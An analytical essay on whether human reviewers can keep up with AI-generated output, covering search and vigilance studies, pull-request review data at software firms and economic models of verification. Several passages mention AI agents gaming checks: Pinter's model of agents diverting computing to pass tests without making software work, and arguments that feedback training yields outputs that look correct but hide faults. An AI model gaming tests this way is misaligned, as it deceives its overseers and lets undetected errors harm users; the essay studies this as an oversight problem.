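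How often each kind of error occurs also affects what reviewers catch. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target and missed more of whichever kind was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. A reviewer who often corrects wrong dates might likewise overlook a rare invented citation.

Some of the laboratory misses may have been slips. In one version of the task, observers who could correct their last answer often did so, which suggests that they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key. Low prevalence might therefore cause misses in fewer situations than the early results implied. However, radiologists have more time to reconsider than these observers did, so slips are less likely to explain the missed cancers.

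Reviewers may also check less on purpose when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out the calculation for a reviewer who can look up any of nine lines in a company's financial statement. Each lookup takes three minutes, and an undetected error loses ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of statements contain an error. A complete check would therefore save time at the old model's error rate of 5% but lose time at the better model's 2%. When the researchers gave the task to an AI reviewer, it checked more as the stated error rate rose. The experiment did not involve people, who may not know the error rate or make the calculation.

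### Long sessions

Detection can also fall during a session, even if the work stays the same. Elze, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) define this *vigilance decrement* as a fall in sensitivity (people find fewer of the real problems) or a rise in specificity (they raise fewer false alarms) as time on task increases. Researchers have found the effect in many repetitive visual tasks, and Bainbridge relied on it for her half-hour limit on watching a display.

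People who check AI-written code may not show the same decline. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six small tasks to do with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28% of these silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, although measurements from a watch suggested that their physiological arousal was declining. However, participants saw their results halfway through, and feedback and practice may have outweighed any tiredness. Six varied tasks are also very different from a day spent approving similar files.

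Reviewers may also change their habits over longer periods. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of habituation in people who review AI-written code. Their behaviour changed in ways consistent with habituation. The researchers had also expected the language of the reviews to deteriorate, but it did not.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort matters for overloaded reviewers because each correction takes time they could spend on the next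 item.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than the experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Of the nine that found it, five recruited online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the three that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. A loan officer has more reason to question the computer than an online worker paid a small fee to guess whether a stranger will reoffend, although a heavy quota could weaken that reason.

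Experts can also miss a machine's errors without deferring to it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors two points off and 55% of those four points off. About a quarter of the ratings were wrong, so rarity is unlikely to explain the misses. The experts seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right (17%) or wrong (21%), so there is little sign that they trusted it blindly.

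Silent defects were also common in the coding experiment, occurring in a third of the tasks. The instructions warned participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

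Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference may not be further evidence that more time improves detection. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the time available or the number of programs to check, so their results cannot show whether the extra time helped participants find the defect or went into repairing it.

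The experiment gave weak evidence that, after a visible failure, reviewers may relax again once they see a single correct output. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a program that had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment a visible failure made no difference to how many silent defects people fixed later.

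### From images to documents

The effect of shorter review time is the safest to apply to AI-generated documents, because patent examiners, like reviewers of those documents, read text, search for sources and justify their decisions. Humans wrote most of the applications they examined, but an examiner who stops searching too early will miss the relevant source regardless of who wrote the application.

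The evidence on rare errors comes mainly from studies of images, so applying it to documents is an assumption. It seems plausible when a reviewer reads through a report looking for anything wrong, because the reviewer, like someone searching an image, decides when to stop looking and how suspicious something must be to flag it. A reviewer who must open the source for each of ten listed claims has less freedom to stop early, so the prevalence effect should be smaller, provided the reviewer actually opens the sources.

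Documents may also be harder to review than mammograms because training can affect which errors they contain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses AI-generated research, argues that training on human feedback teaches a model to produce work that looks correct to human judges. Where the judges cannot tell whether work is correct, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook, and they may be unlike the mistakes reviewers know from human authors. Mammograms do not have this problem, because radiologists' past decisions do not affect how tumours look. The argument has no measurements behind it.

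No published experiment seems to have given people different amounts of language-model output to check and measured d at each level. Most of these studies changed one condition at a time, whereas a firm that buys a better model and raises its volume gives reviewers less time, rarer errors and more reason to trust the output at once. The direction of the change in d is fairly predictable, but the fall from 80% to 50% in the example could be too large or too small.

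### Why falling detection can look like better quality

An organisation normally sees only the errors its reviewers catch, V × p × d. In the example, reviewers caught 40 errors per 1,000 outputs with the old model and 10 per 1,000 with the better one. The true error rate fell from 5% to 2%, a 2.5-fold improvement, but a manager who treats the rejection rate as the error rate would conclude that quality had improved fourfold. The manager would also miss the fivefold rise in undetected errors, which does not appear in the figures.

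Reviewers could produce the same record even if the model had not improved. If the error rate stayed at 5% and detection fell from 80% to 20%, the errors they catch would again fall from 40 to 10 per 1,000 outputs, and the errors they miss would rise from 10 to 40. The rejection rate is the product of p and d, so a manager who sees only rejections cannot tell a better model from a less attentive reviewer. Asking the reviewers would not help if they are as confident about the errors they miss as the programmers were.

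*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. This is a useful warning sign, but reviewers also get faster as they learn the work. Measuring d requires errors that someone other than the reviewer already knows about, so some organisations plant them. Frakes and Wasserman had no set of known errors, so they compared the US patents with decisions from offices that spent more on each application. The US office's own records showed only that examiners with fewer hours granted more patents, which could have meant their applications were better.

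## What happened in software teams when code arrived faster than review

Software companies come closest to supplying the missing measurements, because their tools record each proposed change, each comment on it and many of the later repairs. A programmer submits finished work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code. Colleagues can read it, comment and ask for corrections before somebody merges it into the product. AI agents, which carry out a whole task from an instruction, now write many pull requests.

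Companies that build or use the agents report large gains. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% rise in productivity. Anthropic also said that pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67%. In February 2026, Spotify claimed that its developers had not written a line of code since December, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic sells the tool its engineers were rating. The figures also don't show how much of the code anyone read before merging it.

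Anthropic's guide to software development with agents, published in August 2026, describes how review should change and opens with the sentence "Code is no longer the bottleneck." GitLab's *When code is abundant* (2026) summarises the design: agents' work is checked as they go, and people apply their judgement at a few approval points. GitLab, which sells software for managing code, agrees that the hard part is now trusting the code.

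A lot of code may reach those approval points. GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, up from 538 million the year before. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* reports GitHub's estimate that agents now start more than 40% of pull requests, up from 17% in March. Many of these pull requests presumably belong to personal projects that never had a second reviewer, so the totals are weak evidence of overload at work. Three studies from 2026 compare developers or firms before and after they adopted AI.

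### Much more code, a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The comparison goes back a year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

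The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version of the software.

| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no AI tools) |
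|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The contrast between commits and releases is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The figure of 1.3 for releases therefore reflects only the first two generations of tools, which raised releases by 10% and 20%. With those same tools, commits rose to 2.4 times their earlier level, so the gap is still wide.

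Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do at later stages, including review. But the largest drop in the table, from lines of code to commits, comes before a colleague would normally review anything, and mostly means that each commit contains far more code. Automatic testing can also delay changes later on. O'Reilly cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs such tests, showing that activity rose by 59% while the median team's throughput on its main version of the code fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded. The study by Demirer and colleagues is good evidence that writing code faster does not speed up the whole process equally, but it cannot show how much of the loss is due to review.

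Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road. At 0.25, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm minimising its costs would use only about 2.5% more AI output per unit of human effort.

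A small example shows what this does to output. Let X be the amount of work arriving from an AI-assisted stage and H the human effort at the next stage. If the two have equal weight, the standard production function with an elasticity of 0.25 is

Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Output, Y, is 1 when X and H are both 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.21. If X rises tenfold, Y is 1.26, and further increases in X barely raise it. If X doubles and H, the human effort, also rises by half, Y is 1.68. Extra code raises output much more at a firm that also finds more time for the human work that follows. The equal weights are illustrative. The researchers' model has several successive stages, and each can weaken the gain from the one before.

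Demirer and colleagues assumed their model was right and chose 0.25 as the value that best fits the shrinking gains, so it is not separate evidence that people are the bottleneck. It is also not an elasticity for review alone, because H covers all human work at a stage, such as testing and deciding what to release. Their data come mainly from public projects and leave out most software that companies build for internal use. Company records show more directly what happened to review.

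### A company that tripled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers, none of whom worked there, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

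The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of that increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among other developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by April 2026 it was about 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been.

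That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. Estimates of the average effect over the whole period after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and one was not statistically significant. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

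More people were also submitting code, so the company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests, and a typical one was nearly twice as long. Both V and L in Naito's inequality had increased.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, they approved around half of pull requests without comment.

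He et al. call a review "substantive" if it includes a comment, but a comment is only a rough guide to whether someone checked the code. A careful reviewer may find nothing to say about a small, correct change, and a hurried one may comment on a misspelt name and miss a serious fault. Still, the comments give some idea of where the extra work went. The next table applies the reported shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests and assuming both cover roughly the same months.

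| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, close to the increase in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with each person having a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold. An AI tool will have checked many of those, but that doesn't establish that it can replace a human reviewer.

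People who did review AI-written code did not rush it. After the company set its target, pull requests that it labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more comments. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, who had not become faster.

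### Slower review at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, reports a different response. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and has not yet been peer reviewed. Woodruff (2026) gives the results of the version dated 14 November 2026 in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a commentary in a software newsletter. That version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

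Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after they adopted AI, relying on differences in when firms adopted it. In earlier work with the same supplier, they dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for one of two AI tools. That date is objective but doesn't measure how many engineers used the tool or how much they used it. The comparison also gets harder over time, because 95% of the firms in the previous version of the paper had adopted agents by March 2026, leaving few firms without agents to compare them with.

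Press reports on the study's previous version give smaller effects, which is why summaries disagree. The two versions also cover slightly different sets of firms.

| After a firm adopts AI agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to merge (March) or approval (August) | +49% | +56.1% |
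| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

In the earlier data, the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Infobae reports that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. The number of finished tasks barely changed, and bigger tasks do not explain this, since UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the tasks had not become larger or more complex.

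Review may not be the only reason for the small rise in finished work. A preliminary version of the paper also found no significant increase in new features, and Jellyfish pointed out in response that teams can spend the time they save on extra testing or tidying old code. Teams may also get stuck earlier, when deciding what to build.

In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton estimate that firms devoted 43.4% more labour to review and 22.7% less to coding. They found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff had argued two days before that overloaded teams mostly turn review into a rubber stamp. After reading the paper, he withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm responds by "reading harder".

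The figures support the first half of that revision better than the second. Review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers seem to have spent about as long on each line as before, though this is rough because the two numbers are separate estimates. More comments and corrections could mean that reviewers were paying closer attention or, equally, that the code was worse, as the economists' own model implies. Part of the delay was waiting, since pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer. The review itself then took 58.5% longer, which may include time the author spent on corrections. These firms appear to have maintained their standard of review under a heavier load, but it isn't clear that they raised it.

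They could do so because software reviewers are usually programmers themselves. When an agent takes over some of the coding, it frees people who are qualified to check the result. *Automated Code Review In Practice* cites earlier studies in which developers spent 3.2 hours a week on review at Google and 6.4 hours on open-source projects, which make their code public.<br>

By the Google figure in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a 43% increase would add only about 1.4 hours to each programmer's week. C can therefore rise along with V, at least for a while. The firms that Tate and Yang describe could not raise C this way, because the people generating the reports lacked the expertise to check them.

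### Why review coverage fell in one study and not in the other

The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the increase. At the average firm in Chen and Stratton's data, pull requests rose by about a third, and managers could cover that by moving some hours from coding to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled in number and got longer. Reviewing everything as before would have taken at least three times as much review time, but the company had only one and a half times as many reviewers.

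The company also rewarded engineers for the number of pull requests they merged, so an afternoon spent reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to an engineer's count. Woodruff suspects that the firms in the larger study were more disciplined than most, because they were willing to pay for engineering analytics.

Some of the 655 firms may also have behaved like the single company without this being visible in the average. If most firms added reviewers and a few let code through unread, the average would still show more review labour and longer delays. The time to approval also does not measure how many changes went through without a person's approval.

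In both studies, the code that people did review took longer to review and attracted more comments. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* describes similar delays in data from LinearB, another company that sells tools to engineering managers. Across 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations, those written by agents waited more than five times as long for review as the others. Even in the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests became part of the product within 30 days, compared with 92% of those written by people. In the weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' pull requests did.

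The evidence suggests that firms can absorb a moderate increase in code by waiting longer for reviews and moving staff, but that reviews become less thorough when the increase is much larger. One company had three times its former volume, and the average across many firms was about 1.4 times, so the change could happen almost anywhere between those figures. It probably depends on how much spare time the reviewers had before the increase.

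### What reverts and bug reports miss

If less human review means a lower detection rate, more faults should reach the product. He and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *reverts*, pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. This is reassuring, since a collapse in quality would probably have forced engineers to undo a lot of work.

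A flat revert rate has several possible explanations, though. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Engineers may have skipped human review mainly for safe changes, or the kind of review they skipped may never have found much. Faults may also have got through without anyone noticing them by April 2026.

The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so engineers were undoing more changes than before even though the share had fallen.

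To revert a change, an engineer has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. It is often easier to leave the change in place and submit a fix. Pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests overall. Engineers may have been using AI to clear old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones, but the researchers had no records to distinguish the two.

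He and colleagues checked whether developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks of merging an AI-written change. Developers were about as likely to submit a new feature, which is some evidence against a surge in quick repairs. But the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they call the result only suggestive.

Bug reports have similar gaps, because someone has to run into a fault, recognise it as one and report it. A security hole can go unreported for years, and code that works but is hard to change may never produce a bug report. Firms that adopted agents in 2026 had only a few months for slow faults to appear before the data ended in August. Finding no significant change also does not rule out an increase too small or too variable to detect.

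Woodruff notes that Chen and Stratton had no data on incidents such as outages. In one of their 21 interviews, though, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The employer then required a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code. One interview can't show how common such outages are, but they are a serious harm that a count of bug reports could easily miss.

Neither study measured d, because neither had a set of pull requests with known faults. The results are evidence against a sudden, visible decline in quality, but much weaker evidence that people can stop reading a third of the code without harm.

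### Why hiring adds little review capacity at first

Hiring more programmers would probably help a firm with a long review queue less than it might expect. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code in question, and a new employee, however skilled, doesn't yet know any of it.

A reviewer's familiarity with the system matters because a change can be correct by itself and still break something elsewhere. A function may look unnecessary to a newcomer, while a colleague who has worked on the system for years remembers that the monthly invoices depend on it, a fact the code under review doesn't show.

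A firm therefore has a separate review capacity for each part of its code. Suppose only one engineer understands the payment system, and reviewing changes to it takes 80% of her review time. If the number of changes rises by 35.7%, as it did at the average firm, the reviews will need about 109% of that time and her queue will keep growing. Five new colleagues who know nothing about payments won't shorten the queue at first, and may lengthen it, because she has to teach them.

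In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks drew on his work on an IBM operating system to argue that adding programmers does not speed up a project in proportion, as Fortune (2026) recounts. His argument also applies to review that requires knowledge of the code, because new programmers can use an agent to produce more code long before they can check what others produce.

The 82.8% figure measures who reviews code now and doesn't establish who else could. Teams often assign a pull request to whoever last worked on that part of the program, out of habit or because their software suggests it. A reviewer unfamiliar with the code might find most of the same faults given more time, and the figure doesn't compare how many faults each kind of reviewer catches. New staff also learn the code, so the need for familiarity delays a firm that hires reviewers and adds to its costs, but doesn't permanently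 limit its capacity.

The delay could get longer as agents write more of the code. Programmers used to become familiar with a system largely by writing parts of it. He and colleagues cite research in which AI tools weakened developers' understanding of their code, and other work in which the extra output left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. At the company they studied, the code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million in two years, while reviewers commented on a smaller share of the changes. Each time a reviewer approves an agent's work without comment, the company may end up with more code that nobody knows well enough to review. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who only watch the plant, although no one has yet measured how quickly programmers lose familiarity with their code.

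Eastwood reports that Demirer advises moving resources towards the end of the process, either by retraining existing workers or by hiring. If familiarity with the code matters as much as Chen and Stratton's data suggest, retraining has the advantage, at least in the short term, because existing programmers already know some of it. But retraining can free only as many hours as those programmers were spending on coding.

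Chen and Stratton simulated how the shortage of review would affect software output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These numbers depend on the model and on the unlikely assumption that five years of AI progress will follow a simple path. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to the difference, because letting software approve more changes on its own would shorten the recorded approval time as effectively as helping people check them faster.

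## Why firms check less than they should

A firm can have reviewers to spare and still decide that checking isn't worth the money. Suppose it costs 40 in staff time to review a letter, and 2% of letters contain an error. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each error that slips through costs the firm 1,000 in refunds and complaints. On average, reviewing a letter saves the firm

0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16.

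Suppose each uncaught error costs a firm 1,000, and a review costs 40 but saves the firm only 16 on average. The firm skips the review. If each uncaught error also costs people outside the firm 9,000, perhaps because a customer wrongly loses an insurance payment, the total loss is 10,000 and a review saves 160, four times what it costs. Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an *externality*.

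Over 1,000 letters, the firm saves 40,000 by not reviewing and loses 16,000 through the 16 errors that a reviewer would have caught. It gains 24,000 overall, while outsiders lose 144,000. The firm would start to review if it bore more than 2,500 of the loss from each uncaught error, or a quarter, but it bears only a tenth. An organisation that suffers most of the damage from its own mistakes, as with an error in an internal sales forecast, already has good reason to check.

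A lower error rate weakens the case for checking, as it does for the financial statements in *Counting the Bandages*. Review pays for itself only if at least 5% of the firm's letters contain an error, but it remains worthwhile for society until the error rate falls to 0.5%. Overload also weakens the case, because a rushed reviewer who catches only half the errors saves the firm 10.

The firm can also choose a shallower review. Suppose a quick skim costs 5 and catches 30% of the errors. This saves the firm 6, so it gains 1 by skimming, whereas it would lose 24 on a full review. If we count everyone's losses, the skim has a net benefit of 55 and the full review 120. The firm therefore has a reason to choose the less useful check, and it can still truthfully report that a person looked at every letter.

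### Two costs and four zones of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can act on its own across many kinds of work. Their working paper describes a race between two costs. In slightly simplified notation, the first is

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + F)].

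H measures how much a system has to take into account to do the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and F is the firm's own data. If computing power doubles, the cost halves. The second is

cost to verify = w × t / E,

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth about an output to emerge, and E is the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet.

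Catalini and colleagues count in t the whole period during which an error could surface, because the reviewer remains answerable for it, whereas L in Naito's inequality is only the reviewing time. By their measure, a business strategy that takes an hour to read can still take a very long time to verify.

A firm automates a task when AI can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when verification costs less than B, the most it is willing to spend on checking that task. Together, these conditions give four zones.

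| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

If AI writes the letters in the opening example more cheaply than staff could, the letters fall in the runaway risk zone, because a review costs 40 and the firm would pay at most 16 for it. If the firm had to bear the whole loss, it would pay up to 160, and the letters would fall in the safe industrial zone.

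The *verifiable share* is the proportion of work in that safe zone. Suppose an office has ten equally large tasks, AI is cheaper for eight of them, and the office can afford to check six of the eight. Its verifiable share is 60% of all tasks, or 75% of the tasks it automates. Catalini and colleagues use the second version to calculate the harm from unchecked work:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × N.

N is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share of that work that people can check, and τ is how closely the work matches what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. X is (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × N. With 1,000 units of work, τ at 0.9 and s at 75%, X is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 25. If AI then becomes cheaper for all ten tasks but the office can still check only six, s falls to 60%. If the amount of work also doubles, X rises to 0.1 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 80.

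Catalini and colleagues call X a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output looks sound, passing its tests and meeting its targets, but doesn't do what people wanted. An example is code that works but contains a hidden security weakness. The formula closely resembles V × p × (1 − d), the number of errors that pass review, except that all the harm comes from unchecked work, as if reviewers caught every error in what they examine. Real reviewers miss errors even when they have time, so X probably understates the harm for a given amount of checking.

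In this model, firms have two reasons to check too little. They bear only part of the harm from their mistakes, as in the opening example, and they capture only part of the benefit from checking. A firm that investigates failures produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that its competitors can use without sharing the cost.

### What changes if checking becomes cheap

The most pessimistic predictions depend heavily on how the two costs are modeled. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the cost to verify. As computing power grows, AI can therefore do more and more tasks, while people can check no more than before. Catalini and colleagues prove that the share of tasks AI can do eventually reaches 100%, but the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens in their model only because they assume that human checking doesn't improve at the same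 pace.

Suppose a task costs 200 to automate, 80 to verify and 120 for a person to do, and the firm will spend at most 50 on verification. If computing power doubles, automation costs 100, so the firm automates the task without verifying it, and the task enters the runaway risk zone. If better tools also halve the cost of verification to 40, the firm verifies the output and the task enters the safe industrial zone instead.

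Catalini and colleagues recognise that some results are easy to check. For example, a scientist can test an AI system's prediction of a protein's shape without understanding how the system made it. They also discuss better monitoring tools and using AI to check AI, which gets cheaper as computing grows. They reject AI checking as a general solution by adding a large penalty for mistakes that the two systems share. The size of that penalty is another assumption, so the model can't show that automatic checks would fail.

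The assumption that checking is expensive is most plausible when t is long. A reviewer can use a tool that finds a cited article in seconds to check whether a quotation is accurate, but the tool can't show whether a five-year business plan will succeed. The low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software is consistent with the assumption, though the estimate covers more than review.

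In the opening example, a tool that cut the cost of a review from 40 to 10 would solve the problem without regulation, since the review would save the firm 16. At any cost between 16 and 160, the firm rejects a review that would benefit everyone taken together. This result requires only that outsiders bear some of the loss and that a review costs more than the firm alone would gain. It doesn't depend on checking costs staying high forever or automation costs falling.

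Pinter (2026), however, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that would spend slightly too much on checking their AI agents if there were no shared risk. The agents may divert computing capacity to an unauthorised purpose, such as passing a test without making the software work. Owners can discourage this with verification, for example by adding hidden tests. A single firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its agents. But when every firm does so, production expands, firms compete for a fixed number of workers, and wages rise, so each owner gains less from verification than expected.

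If diverted computing also raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy, verification also benefits others. Pinter finds that this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. Firms therefore check too little only if the harm to outsiders is large enough, as in the opening example, where it is nine times the firm's own loss. A less ambiguous result in Pinter's model is that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification, starting from what firms would choose for themselves, makes people better off, because fewer resources are at risk of diversion and useful production hardly changes.

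Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, enjoyed the ideas in Catalini and colleagues' paper but suspected that AI had written parts of it and that some of the economic theory was there for show (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 447*). The paper acknowledges help from four chatbots, and it leaves the full mathematics of several extensions, including those on verification markets and excessive deployment, to a later version. Its formulas are useful for seeing which assumptions lead to which results, but they are a poor basis for a forecast.

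### Where future reviewers come from

Bainbridge worried about operators who get no practice, and Catalini and colleagues model a similar problem. They predict that automating the routine work of junior staff will reduce the supply of capable reviewers, an effect they call the "missing junior loop".

In the simpler version of the model, experience settles at

E* = (M + P) / δ,

where M is time spent on routine work, P is time spent on simulated practice and δ (delta) is the share of experience that people lose each year. Suppose M is 0.5, P is zero and δ is 10%, so that E* is 5. If automation halves the routine work, E* falls to 2.5, and the cost to verify eventually doubles. The change is slow, however. After five years, experience has fallen only to about 4, and checking costs about a quarter more. A firm could save money on junior staff for years before it noticed a shortage of reviewers.

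Some evidence suggests that the first step is happening. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%, a figure from research that Catalini and colleagues cite. Experience also seems to matter for reviewing. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners.

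But a fall in junior employment doesn't by itself show that there will be too few reviewers later. Some of the missing juniors might have left the profession anyway, and those who remain might learn faster with AI. Weak demand for staff could also explain part of the fall. To get direct evidence, researchers would have to follow people who began their careers with AI and test how well they review several years later.

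The formula for experience also makes the questionable assumption that people gain experience from routine work and simulated practice but not from checking. Yet the improvement in the second half of the coding experiment suggests that people can learn from checking when they get feedback. Catalini and colleagues do expect checking to improve the AI, because experts' corrections become training data that helps firms automate more of the experts' work. They call this the "codifier's curse". If reviewers learned from the same corrections, the decline in experience would be smaller. But a junior who approves documents and never hears what was wrong with them would still learn little.

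The prediction also depends on pay. With a fixed wage, a reviewer with twice the experience costs half as much per check. But Catalini and colleagues also suggest that experts' pay could rise faster than their experience. If twice the experience triples the wage, each check costs 50% more. Under the formula, less experienced reviewers would then cost less per check, whereas the junior-loop argument requires a loss of experience to raise the cost of checking.

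Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated practice to replace the lost routine work, but they acknowledge that a computer can automate any task it can simulate perfectly. The practice also costs money, and a firm that spends three years training a reviewer loses much of the benefit if a competitor then hires her. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training.

### Why employees skip checks that would help the firm

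An employee may gain nothing from doing a review that would benefit the firm. Fahn and Li make this point in *The Evaluation Tax*, an essay published in January 2026 by CAMO, a research centre at the University of Hong Kong. Managers reward what they can see, such as finished reports and slides, and rarely notice careful checking. Before AI, a long and polished report was some evidence of effort. Now anyone can generate one in minutes, so its length and polish are little indication of whether the author checked the facts.

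"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks good but has little substance. The original definition, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the receiver has to interpret, correct or redo the work. The author gets credit for finishing quickly, while a colleague does the extra work. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) includes the article that popularised the term among headlines based on weak methods, so it is unclear how common workslop is. The argument about incentives requires only that managers reward output they can't easily judge, however common workslop is.

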